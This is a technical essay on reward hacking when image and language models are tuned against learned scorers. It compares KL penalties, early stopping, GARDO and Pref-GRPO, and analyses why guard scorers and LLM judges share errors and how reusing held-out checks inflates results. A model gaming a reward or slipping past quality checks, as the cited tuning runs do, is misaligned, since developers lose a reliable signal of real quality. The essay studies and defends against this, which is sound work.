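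$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$

The best of $m$ independent draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Staying within $K$ nats is roughly like choosing among $e^K$ draws, so the gain is at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The data set a second limit on the gain, and the lower of the two applies. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, so if a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, the set includes at most $2pM$ relevant ones on average.

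The rule implies steeply diminishing returns. Increasing $pM$ from a thousand to a million doubles its logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The rule also suggests limiting $K$ to about $\log(pM)$. With 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, that is 6.9 nats. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$, so the peak gain grows very slowly with $M$. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root was consistently better by a significant margin only with the larger reward models and noise-free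 labels.

This is good evidence about how the best achievable gain grows with data, but weaker support for the recommended limit. The researchers found each peak by consulting the gold score, and their fits describe the peak's height, not the divergence at which it occurs. They also cannot measure $p$ for a real model, and call it a stylised quantity. If $p$ were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the limit in the example would fall from 6.9 nats to 4.6. They optimised by selecting or reweighting existing responses, and leave training and human labels to future work.

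The rule also applies only to rewards learned from comparisons. An OCR program used as a narrow metric has no $M$ to increase.

### Whether a penalty is more than early stopping

The usual way to limit reinforcement learning is a KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty made the model settle closer to that point, which they describe as akin to early stopping. They caution that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

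Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images. Their Flow-GRPO runs with a penalty kept their guard scores up without losing the gain on the narrow metric. Early stopping of a run without a penalty would have preserved quality only by giving up some of that gain. They therefore say that a penalty is not empirically equivalent to early stopping, although training with a penalty takes longer.

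These findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared models at the same divergence, while Liu and colleagues compared them at the same narrow score. Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The higher proxy score had no value in their experiment, because only the gold score counted. But when the narrow metric measures correct spelling, a higher score at the same overall quality is a benefit.

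The best argument for a penalty comes from a third Flow-GRPO task, in which PickScore was the reward. Without a penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty kept the variety. None of the scorers measured variety, and their scores showed little sign of the collapse. The aesthetic score was 6.15 without the penalty and 5.92 with it, so a developer relying on that score would have preferred the collapsed model.

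### What a penalty costs

The penalty in Flow-GRPO depends on the squared difference between the directions in which the tuned and original models move the picture at each step of generation. He et al. object that this penalty slows learning, because the original model is usually poor at the task tuning is meant to improve. As the tuned model gets better, it moves further from the original and the penalty begins to outweigh the reward.

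GARDO penalises only suspicious images. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the narrow metric, then subtracts the average share that the image beats on an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. GARDO initially penalises the 10% of images with the highest values, and adjusts that share during training.

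The table compares this with the alternatives after 600 training steps for the text task and 2,000 for GenEval. HPSv3 is a preference model that was not used in any of the training runs.

| Model | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text tuning | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
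| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the narrow scores of the unrestricted runs with much less damage. On GenEval, though, its HPSv3 score was lower than the untuned model's, while applying the penalty to every image raised the score above the untuned model's. GARDO reduces the trade-off between learning speed and quality but doesn't eliminate it.

The runs in the table have equal numbers of steps, so the slower run, which uses an ordinary penalty, may only need more time. To test this, He and colleagues used another training method, DiffusionNFT. With a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 at 400 steps to 0.90 at 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04. A run without a penalty scored 0.94 on GenEval at 400 steps, but only 5.66 on HPSv3. The extra training was therefore well worth doing, but quality declined as it continued, so someone would still have to decide when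 to stop.

A strong penalty can also prevent the model from learning something useful. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the model with no penalty drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time. The figure was 27% with $\beta = 0.01$, 9% with $\beta = 0.04$, and 38% with GARDO.

GARDO gets part of its speed from replacing the reference model with the current one whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and otherwise after every 100 steps. This stops the penalty from dominating, but it also removes any fixed limit on the total distance from the incumbent, because many small, permitted moves can add up.

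### Repairing the reward

Another approach is to make the reward itself harder to exploit. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces some reward hacking to dividing by the group's standard deviation when calculating how strongly to push the model toward or away from each image. Four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get pushes of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Four nearly identical images with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get the same pushes, even though the differences may be only scorer noise. In the paper's experiments, tuning on HPSv2 led to oversaturated images, and tuning on UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark ones while the score kept rising.

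Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A pairwise scorer compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, and that it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to score each one accurately. They report an improvement of 5.84 percentage points on a benchmark they introduce in the same paper.

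The argument about spread is the weaker one. If the comparisons are consistent, four images have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The program also divides these by their standard deviation, so the pushes are again −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, however similar the images are. Any benefit must therefore come mostly from better judgments about which image is best. He and colleagues address the scaling problem more simply, by not dividing by the standard deviation at all. This reduced the damage in their experiments but didn't remove it, as the run without a penalty in the table shows.

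Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that early stopping fails to address the causes of reward hacking. They tuned an image model on CLIP, a measure of prompt match, and tracked three other scorers. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, but scores from the preference models HPS and HP had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. ICT and HP predict people's choices between images about equally well (87.6% and 88.5% accuracy), yet a check based on ICT would have passed the tuned model, while one based on HP would have flagged it. This strongly supports the sceptical view of guard scorers.

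The same data make early stopping look better than the researchers suggest. At 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen 3.4% and neither preference score had fallen by as much as 0.1%. A developer who stopped there would have kept nearly half the gain with almost no measured loss.

Their own remedy is to give each prompt a separate target, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Before training, the model generates several images for a prompt, and a program scores them on several rewards. The method keeps the images that no other image matches or beats on every reward, and training moves the model's weaker outputs towards those images' scores. The target is therefore a set of scores the model has already achieved on that prompt, instead of the highest score it can find. Human raters preferred the results to those of rival methods nearly 80% of the time.

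A developer can also retrain the reward model on fresh preferences as the outputs change. Using the formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $bd\log k$ to the final gain. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and four stages, the gain at $d = 20$ would rise from about 5 to 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Retraining also requires new human judgments at every stage.

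### Setting the limit

One reply to the third view is that somebody has to choose the limit, and choosing it well requires measuring quality. Gao and colleagues found their peaks with the gold model. Liu and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty for each task, with a $\beta$ for PickScore only a quarter of that for the other two, and checked quality with separate scorers. GARDO uses two scorers to select which images to penalise. Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model, in effect a held-out quality check, to look for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the program drops the unreliable reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

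A limit in nats is also hard to transfer between settings. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, so 10 nats may be too much for best-of-$n$ and almost nothing for reinforcement learning. They add that some changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. If tuning moved the model by 10 nats on one prompt in 100 and left the rest unchanged, the average divergence would be 0.1 nats, which is within a limit of 4 nats even if every image for those prompts was ruined.

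However, developers could set a limit without running an automatic guard scorer on every candidate. They could pay for human votes on a few trial runs, use them to choose a limit, and apply it to many later runs. Gao and colleagues offer some support for reusing a limit, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence. The evidence for images is less encouraging, because Liu and colleagues needed penalties of different strengths for different rewards on the same model.

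The two safeguards can also work together. A moderate penalty keeps the outputs closer to those the guard scorer rates reliably, and a falling guard score can show that the penalty is too weak. But if developers choose the penalty by comparing guard scores, the final candidate needs a fresh check that wasn't used in that choice.

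## Whether the second scorer makes different mistakes

Much of the dispute over guard scorers is about whether their errors differ from those of the narrow metric. For a given candidate,

$\Delta G = \Delta Q + \Delta E$

where $\Delta G$ is the candidate's average guard score minus the incumbent's, $\Delta Q$ is the change in true quality and $\Delta E$ is the change in the scorer's average error. A constant error does no harm, because a scorer that marks every image 10 points too high still gives the right difference. The trouble comes from errors that grow as tuning changes the images.

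Suppose tuning lowers true quality by 3 points on the 100-point scale and makes colours much more saturated. Suppose also that the guard scorer, like the narrow metric, overrates saturated colour, and that this adds 2.5 points to the candidate's average. The guard score then falls by only 0.5. With a tolerance of 1 point, the loss looks acceptable, although the true loss is three times that.

More prompts only make the estimate of −0.5 more precise. The table gives the chance that this candidate passes a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 1, based on the spread of paired differences from the 400-prompt example.

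| Prompts | Standard error | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 0.19 | 84% |
| 6,400 | 0.09 | Over 99.9% |

The guard scorer can miss a regression even if it shares only some of the narrow metric's errors. Suppose the narrow metric is a preference model on the same scale, and its score rises by 5 points while true quality falls by 3. Its error has then grown by 8 points. If the guard scorer's error grows by 2.5 points, less than a third as much, its score falls by only 0.5 points. If its error grows by 3 points, its score doesn't change, and if its error grows by more than that, its score rises.

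Failing to penalize a fault is also an error. If extra fingers lower true quality by 3 points and the score doesn't change, $\Delta E$ is +3 and cancels the loss. Two scorers with completely different designs can both make this error.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared mistakes is the image encoder, the part of a scorer that turns a picture into numbers. PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic predictor all use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so a detail that CLIP represents poorly is hard for any of them to score. ImageReward uses a different encoder, BLIP, while DeQA and UnifiedReward use multimodal language models.

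Scorers that share an encoder can still reward different qualities. In experiments on filling in missing parts of images, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that HPSv2 favoured bright lighting, vivid colours and rich detail, whereas PickScore favoured dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. If tuning on HPSv2 made images garish, PickScore might well be a good guard scorer despite the shared encoder.

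Preference data may matter more. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) measured how facial attributes correlated with scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, all trained on human choices. This pattern did not appear in CLIP or in an aesthetic predictor trained without such preference data. Since several of the affected models started from CLIP, they probably acquired the bias from the human choices. Human raters might then miss it, because they have the same bias.

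Another common bias is toward clean, polished images. *Position* (2025), a paper on how preference models narrow artistic expression, collected photographs with deliberate blur, grain and similar effects. For each photograph, the researchers wrote one prompt that asked for the effect and another that left it out, then generated a clean image from the second. HPSv3 strongly favoured the clean images, even when it scored both images against the prompt that asked for the effect. A guard scorer with this bias would be little help in detecting that tuning had made the model unable to produce rough images.

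For language-model judges, a different developer is less protection than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two text responses and recorded which choices disagreed with trusted labels. Their main set had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their effective number is

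$n_{eff} = n/(1 + (n-1)\bar\rho)$

The ten judges' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.206$, so together they gave as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

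*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The effect of the developer was less clear in the newer experiment, where the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one.

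A weak judge can make too many errors to be the best check, even if those errors are independent. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The remaining source of shared mistakes is the rating instructions. If they never mention lettering, every judge that follows them may ignore it. Rewording them may not be enough, since Hossain and colleagues found no difference on their main dataset in error correlation between judges given the same prompt style and judges given different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge, whose developer had warned that it might read negation and scope too literally. Language models told to pay attention to negation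 and scope still repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The paper suggests several possible causes, including unstated conventions in the marking scheme, but its data can't show which are responsible.

### Agreement before and after tuning

Checking how often two scorers agree on the incumbent's images does little to rule out shared error on the candidate's. Suppose both scorers overrate heavily saturated images by 5 points, and such images make up 2% of the incumbent's output and 52% of the candidate's. The average error rises from 0.1 to 2.6 points, which is the increase of 2.5 in the example. A sample of 400 incumbent images would contain only about eight saturated ones, so the flaw would hardly affect any measure of agreement.

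In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed that reward models for text can be about equally accurate and still prefer different outputs. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, and made five reward models from each copy. On ordinary comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For the largest ones, trained to judge summaries, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time.

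The outputs a reward model picked got higher scores from reward models that shared its pretraining run than from those that did not. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. This gives some support to the view that a second scorer makes different mistakes, since even a new random seed in pretraining can produce a scorer that gives lower scores to some of the outputs another scorer overrates.

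Some exploits worked on all of the reward models, however. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a dialogue model, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models, and with the average of all five. The preference data showed no preference for lists, which were about equally common in the preferred and rejected answers. Tuning a summarisation model on the combined reward doubled the length of its summaries.

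The same experiments compared two guard scorers. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward, and the other was PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen those data. PaLM-2's win rates showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. Both scorers were automatic, so PaLM-2 could have been wrong, but the result is what one would expect if the larger reward model shared the reward's mistakes.

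The check can still work when the two scorers partly overlap. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tuned an image model on a new preference-based reward and used PickScore as the held-out measure. The two rose together at first, but later in training PickScore stalled or even declined. By then the model was sometimes adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style. A model whose PickScore had only stalled would still pass a comparison with the incumbent, but a developer watching the trend could stop the run.

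### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues give the most complete account of how image scores change when a model is tuned on one of them. They tuned Janus-Pro with four reward settings: HPS, an object detector, a model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. The table covers the three single-reward runs on the smaller model, which has about a billion parameters.

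| Reward in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic | Object detector, prompt match |
| Object detector | Object detector | HPS, aesthetic, DeQA |
| Prompt-match model | Prompt match | HPS, aesthetic, DeQA |

PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore, a question-answering scorer, did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated.

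The aesthetic predictor was therefore a useful warning when the reward was the object detector, but it was misleading when the reward was HPS, because HPS-trained models drew striking colours and vivid backgrounds that raised both the HPS and aesthetic scores. A guard scorer can work well for one tuning run and badly for another, so calling it "independent" means little unless the reward is named.

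After the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro was tuned on HPS, its aesthetic score on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. In the smaller Janus-Pro, both scores rose, with realism going from 0.36 to 0.45. However, the smaller model's faithfulness score on another benchmark, EvalAlign, fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.757. A developer checking the smaller model for regressions could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark they used.

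Distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues made the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images described earlier to test whether scorers respond to such faults. They counted a tie as half correct when calculating accuracy.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
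| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-match model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. HPS and DeQA are inside that range, so they show no sign of responding to these faults. The aesthetic predictor is just below it, which suggests that it slightly favours the flawed images. A developer who tuned on HPS and used DeQA as the guard would have two scorers that differ in design but both miss these faults.

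Ties are less harmful than wrong answers. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in almost half the pairs, but when the scores differed, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward. A scorer with many ties needs more prompts to detect a loss, and more prompts would help here because UnifiedReward is usually right when it doesn't tie.

The researchers built a scorer, ArtifactReward, to add to the training signal. It was right in 161 pairs and tied in two. They optimised its instructions on about 200 labelled images, and the paper doesn't say whether the diagnostic pairs included any of these images, so its accuracy of 80% may be too high.

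### When the reward is a preference model

The human-preference run in Flow-GRPO is the clearest case where the held-out scorers' ratings did not fall while the outputs got worse. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, with and without a KL penalty. The reward column comes from the task's test prompts, and the other columns come from DrawBench.

| Model | PickScore (reward) | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
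|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| No penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| With penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

All four guard scores were higher than the untuned model's even for the run without a penalty, whose images had converged on one style. Given enough prompts, that candidate would have passed a non-inferiority test on any of the four. On the object-counting and lettering tasks, however, all four scores fell when there was no penalty.

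Liu and colleagues think the scores held up because PickScore probably overlaps with the evaluation metrics. That is plausible for ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which also predict human preferences, but less convincing for DeQA, which measures distortion and damaged texture. Perhaps each image did improve, and the only loss was in variety, which none of these scorers measures. Mao and colleagues observed that optimising PickScore tends to sacrifice image quality, which would favour the overlap explanation, but that observation does not come from this model.

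The contrast between the tasks still suggests that the two scorers are more likely to make different mistakes when the narrow metric is a fixed program, such as an OCR score, and the held-out check is a preference model. A developer should be most suspicious of a pass when both are preference models, because they are more likely to share errors.

### How much several correlated tests add

A developer can add more scorers in the hope that at least one has different flaws. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how many tests a developer would need if a candidate had to pass them all. His main example has 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one. An unacceptable candidate passes each test 30% of the time, and an acceptable one 95% of the time. The developer wants 99% of released candidates to be acceptable.

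If the tests are independent, each test a candidate passes multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17. The odds start at 1 to 100 and must reach 99 to 1, an increase by a factor of 9,900. Passing eight tests multiplies them by about 10,100, which is just enough.

For correlated tests, he gives each candidate a hidden score on test $j$ of

$S_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,\theta + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_j$

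where $\theta$ is the same for every test and $\varepsilon_j$ is separate for each. The candidate passes if $S_j$ exceeds a threshold that gives the stated error rates. A bad candidate with a high $\theta$ has a flaw that most of the tests miss.

| Latent correlation ($\rho$) | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

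These figures are calculated from assumed error rates. The extreme ones, such as the 5,182 guard scorers, depend heavily on the pool of candidates and don't apply to a developer choosing among five checkpoints from a careful run. With 20 tests at a correlation of 0.3, only 86% of released candidates are acceptable if bad candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, but 99.8% are if the two are equally common. In the second case, a developer could allow each candidate up to two failed tests and still have 99% of released candidates be acceptable, while keeping 87% of the good ones.

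The correlation is hard to estimate. It applies to hidden scores within the group of good candidates or the group of bad ones, so estimating it requires candidates that someone has already labelled good or bad. Neither the correlation between two benchmarks nor the 0.21 measured by Hossain and colleagues can replace it. In another example, with 500 checkpoints and 12 tests, Pollanen shows that the expected number of bad releases is 0.4 if the correlation is 0.2 and 4.3 if it is 0.4.

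His model also assumes that all tests have the same error rates and share a single common factor. As long as $\rho$ is below 1, every test has some independent chance of catching any flaw, so a large enough suite always succeeds. Real scorers may have no such chance with some flaws. If none of them responds to duplicated limbs, adding more scorers of the same kind will never catch that flaw.

How developers combine the scores also matters. Suppose nine guard scorers share the bias towards saturated colour and show a loss of 0.5, while a tenth doesn't and shows the true loss of 3. The average loss is 0.75, which is within a tolerance of 1. Requiring the candidate to pass every scorer would block it, but one scorer with an unusual bias, such as PickScore's towards muted colours, could then also block a candidate whose brighter images were an improvement.

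Training against several scorers at once is no substitute for this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the combined judgments of several evaluators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The combined reward kept rising after true accuracy began to fall. None of the evaluators was held out, so the experiment doesn't test a guard scorer, but it shows that tuning can produce answers that several models all overrate.

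### Testing a guard on known damage

Developers can find many of these problems by testing a guard scorer before they rely on it. They can damage copies of the incumbent's images by blurring them, oversaturating them or covering them in stray lettering. The prompt and the composition stay the same, so any change in score comes from the damage. For faults that are hard to add with software, such as extra limbs, people can sort generated images into clean and flawed pairs, as in the Janus-Pro study.

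Each kind of damage needs to be tested at several strengths. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) changed attributes within a single image, tested four common scorers, including PickScore and HPSv2, and found that the response followed an inverted U. With a response of that shape, a small increase in saturation could raise the score and a large one could lower it, so testing at only one strength could mislead us about the scorer.

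Artificial damage may not resemble what tuning produces, so the next step is to test the guard on outputs from models already known to be reward-hacked. A developer can keep bad checkpoints from earlier runs and check whether each one scores lower than the incumbent on the guard. Checkpoints tuned on the same narrow metric are the most informative, because the guard has to catch the flaws that this metric rewards.

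No single list covers all such flaws. Ban and colleagues saw unrequested, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the drift was towards animation. Ban and colleagues also note that a single image can reveal garbled text, but that a drift in style is easier to judge next to the frozen model's image for the same prompt. They used both kinds of check as training rewards, not as held-out checks.

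The test set should also include good candidates, because a scorer that disagrees with the rest can be wrong. In an example from *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026), two methods drew the four dogs the prompt asked for and scored highest on HPSv2 and HPSv3. ImageReward ranked one of them last, below the unmodified model. As a guard scorer, ImageReward might have raised a false alarm there, even though it did best of the existing scorers on the pairs with structural faults.

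Simple image statistics can supplement the learned scorers. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracked four preference scorers along with the average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness of the images. These statistics can't show whether a change is good or bad, but a sharp rise in saturation would give the developer in the opening example a reason to distrust a guard score that had fallen by only 0.5.

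A few hundred human votes can then estimate the error directly. Under the illustrative score-to-vote conversion used to set tolerances, a true loss of 3 points gives the candidate a win rate of 42.6%, and a loss of 0.5 gives 48.8%. With 400 independent votes, the 95% interval is about 5 percentage points either way, which would usually be enough to show that the guard score was wrong. This works only if the voters don't share the scorer's bias.

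### What would settle the dispute

Existing experiments can't show how often a well-chosen guard scorer catches real damage, because each covers only a few tuning runs, and using thousands of prompts doesn't make up for that. The Janus-Pro and Flow-GRPO studies also rely mainly on automatic scores and example images to show that a tuned model got worse.

A better experiment would tune several image models on many narrow metrics and save checkpoints throughout. People would compare each checkpoint with its incumbent in blind votes, and the researchers would choose the guard scorers and tolerances before seeing any votes. They could then report how many harmful checkpoints each guard caught and how many good ones it blocked. They would report these results separately for guards that share an encoder or preference data with the reward and guards that don't.

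The study would have to be large, because even if a guard caught the damage in 27 of 30 harmful runs, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from 74% to 97%. A rate near the top of that range, on kinds of damage not used to choose the guard, would largely support the favourable view. If guards with separate encoders and data missed harmful runs about as often as closely related ones, the sceptics would be right that a second scorer adds little, and the money would be better spent on votes or gentler tuning.

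## Whether repeated use makes the check unreliable

A developer who runs the guard scorer on every checkpoint and keeps the highest-scoring one is optimising the guard score, even though the score is never used in training. That checkpoint will tend to look better than it is. It may have scored well by chance on the particular prompts in the set, in which case testing it on fresh prompts removes the error. It may also have a feature that the guard scorer overrates on any prompts, and fresh prompts don't correct for that.

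### Choosing the luckiest checkpoint

Suppose a tuning run yields 20 checkpoints, each with a true loss right at the tolerance. Each has a 5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test by luck. If the 20 results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates that score. The highest of 20 independent errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. With the standard error of 0.38 from the 400-prompt example, the top score among 20 equally good checkpoints is about 0.7 points too high on average, which is most of a 1-point tolerance.

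However, checkpoints from one run are not independent. The developer subtracts the same incumbent scores from all of them, so if the incumbent scored low by chance on these prompts, every checkpoint looks better. If each pair of models has a correlation of 0.8, as the candidate and incumbent did in the earlier example, the shared incumbent alone gives two checkpoints' paired differences a correlation of 0.5. Checkpoints also tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the incumbent. If two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.92, their paired differences have a correlation of 0.8.

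| Correlation between paired differences | Chance that at least one of 20 passes | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.32 |

When models make similar predictions, luck in the choice of test examples raises or lowers all their scores together, which leaves less random variation between scores for the developer to select on. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers' predictions are similar enough to keep a test set useful for longer than the standard theory suggests.

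By the same arithmetic, luck on the prompts probably doesn't explain most of the nine-point gap between the two judges' win rates for Ban and colleagues' final model. With a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, picking the best of their five checkpoints would add about 1.7 points on average, or less if the checkpoints were correlated.

### A search through 100 harmful candidates

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated what happens when a developer tests many candidates on the same data and releases any that passes. Every candidate's true loss was 0.0205, above the tolerance of 0.02, so releasing any of them was an error. Each test used 2,048 observations. With 100 candidates, the developer released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

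The 97.5% is close to a worst case. The simulation used independent scores for the candidates, and Zhang, Wu and Qian point out that this leaves out the dependence between nearby checkpoints. The harm also exceeded the tolerance by only 0.0005. A candidate with a true loss of 0.03 would pass only if its measured score were about 3.9 standard errors better than its true score. With 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one would be released is about 0.5%. When the prompt set is reasonably large, repeated searching mostly lets through candidates that are only slightly beyond the tolerance.

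### When each result shapes the next candidate

The discussion so far assumes that the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. But a developer may see a low guard score, strengthen the KL penalty, then tune and run the check again. Each new candidate then depends on the held-out prompts through the earlier results, and the inflation can be much larger.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses random data to show that reusing a held-out set can make it unreliable. The experiment had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 that were strongest in the training set into one classifier. Because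 the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out examples.

By comparison, choosing the best of 500 random classifiers would produce an apparent accuracy of about 51.5%. The analyst's error was much larger because the classifier combined 500 small chance gains instead of selecting one large one. A developer who makes many small changes to a tuning recipe, and keeps each one that raises the guard score on the same prompts, does something similar on a smaller scale.

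### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to control how much the analyst learns from the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For a guard scorer, it would use one set of prompts that the developer can see and another that only the program can access:

1. The developer submits a candidate, and the program computes its average score on both sets.
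2. The program compares the two averages. If they differ by less than a threshold, plus a little random noise, it returns the average from the visible set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the average from the hidden set with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

As long as the visible score is about right, the developer learns only that the two sets agree, which helps little in fitting the hidden prompts. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them draw on the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this condition the method's main limit, because the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

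In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. But its threshold was 0.04, so its answers could be wrong by about that much, or 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is too coarse for a tolerance of 1 point.

The formal guarantee also needs far more data than a developer is likely to have. For 20 candidates, an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires more than 1.1 million hidden prompts. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with much less data, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to a check with only 400 prompts.

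Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of answers. The same counting applies to release checks. After 19 pass-or-fail verdicts, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible histories, and each could lead the developer to build a different 20th candidate. But if the developer stops at the first pass, only a history of 19 failures can lead to a 20th candidate. The hidden prompts can then affect whether the developer builds a 20th candidate, but not what it is. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 is therefore enough, even if the developer built each candidate in response to the last failure. This works only if the developer sees just the verdicts, not the scores or the images.

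### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels. An entrant can climb an ordinary leaderboard without learning anything. They submit many sets of random guesses, keep the sets that get more than half the labels right, and then submit the majority vote of those sets. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the apparent gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

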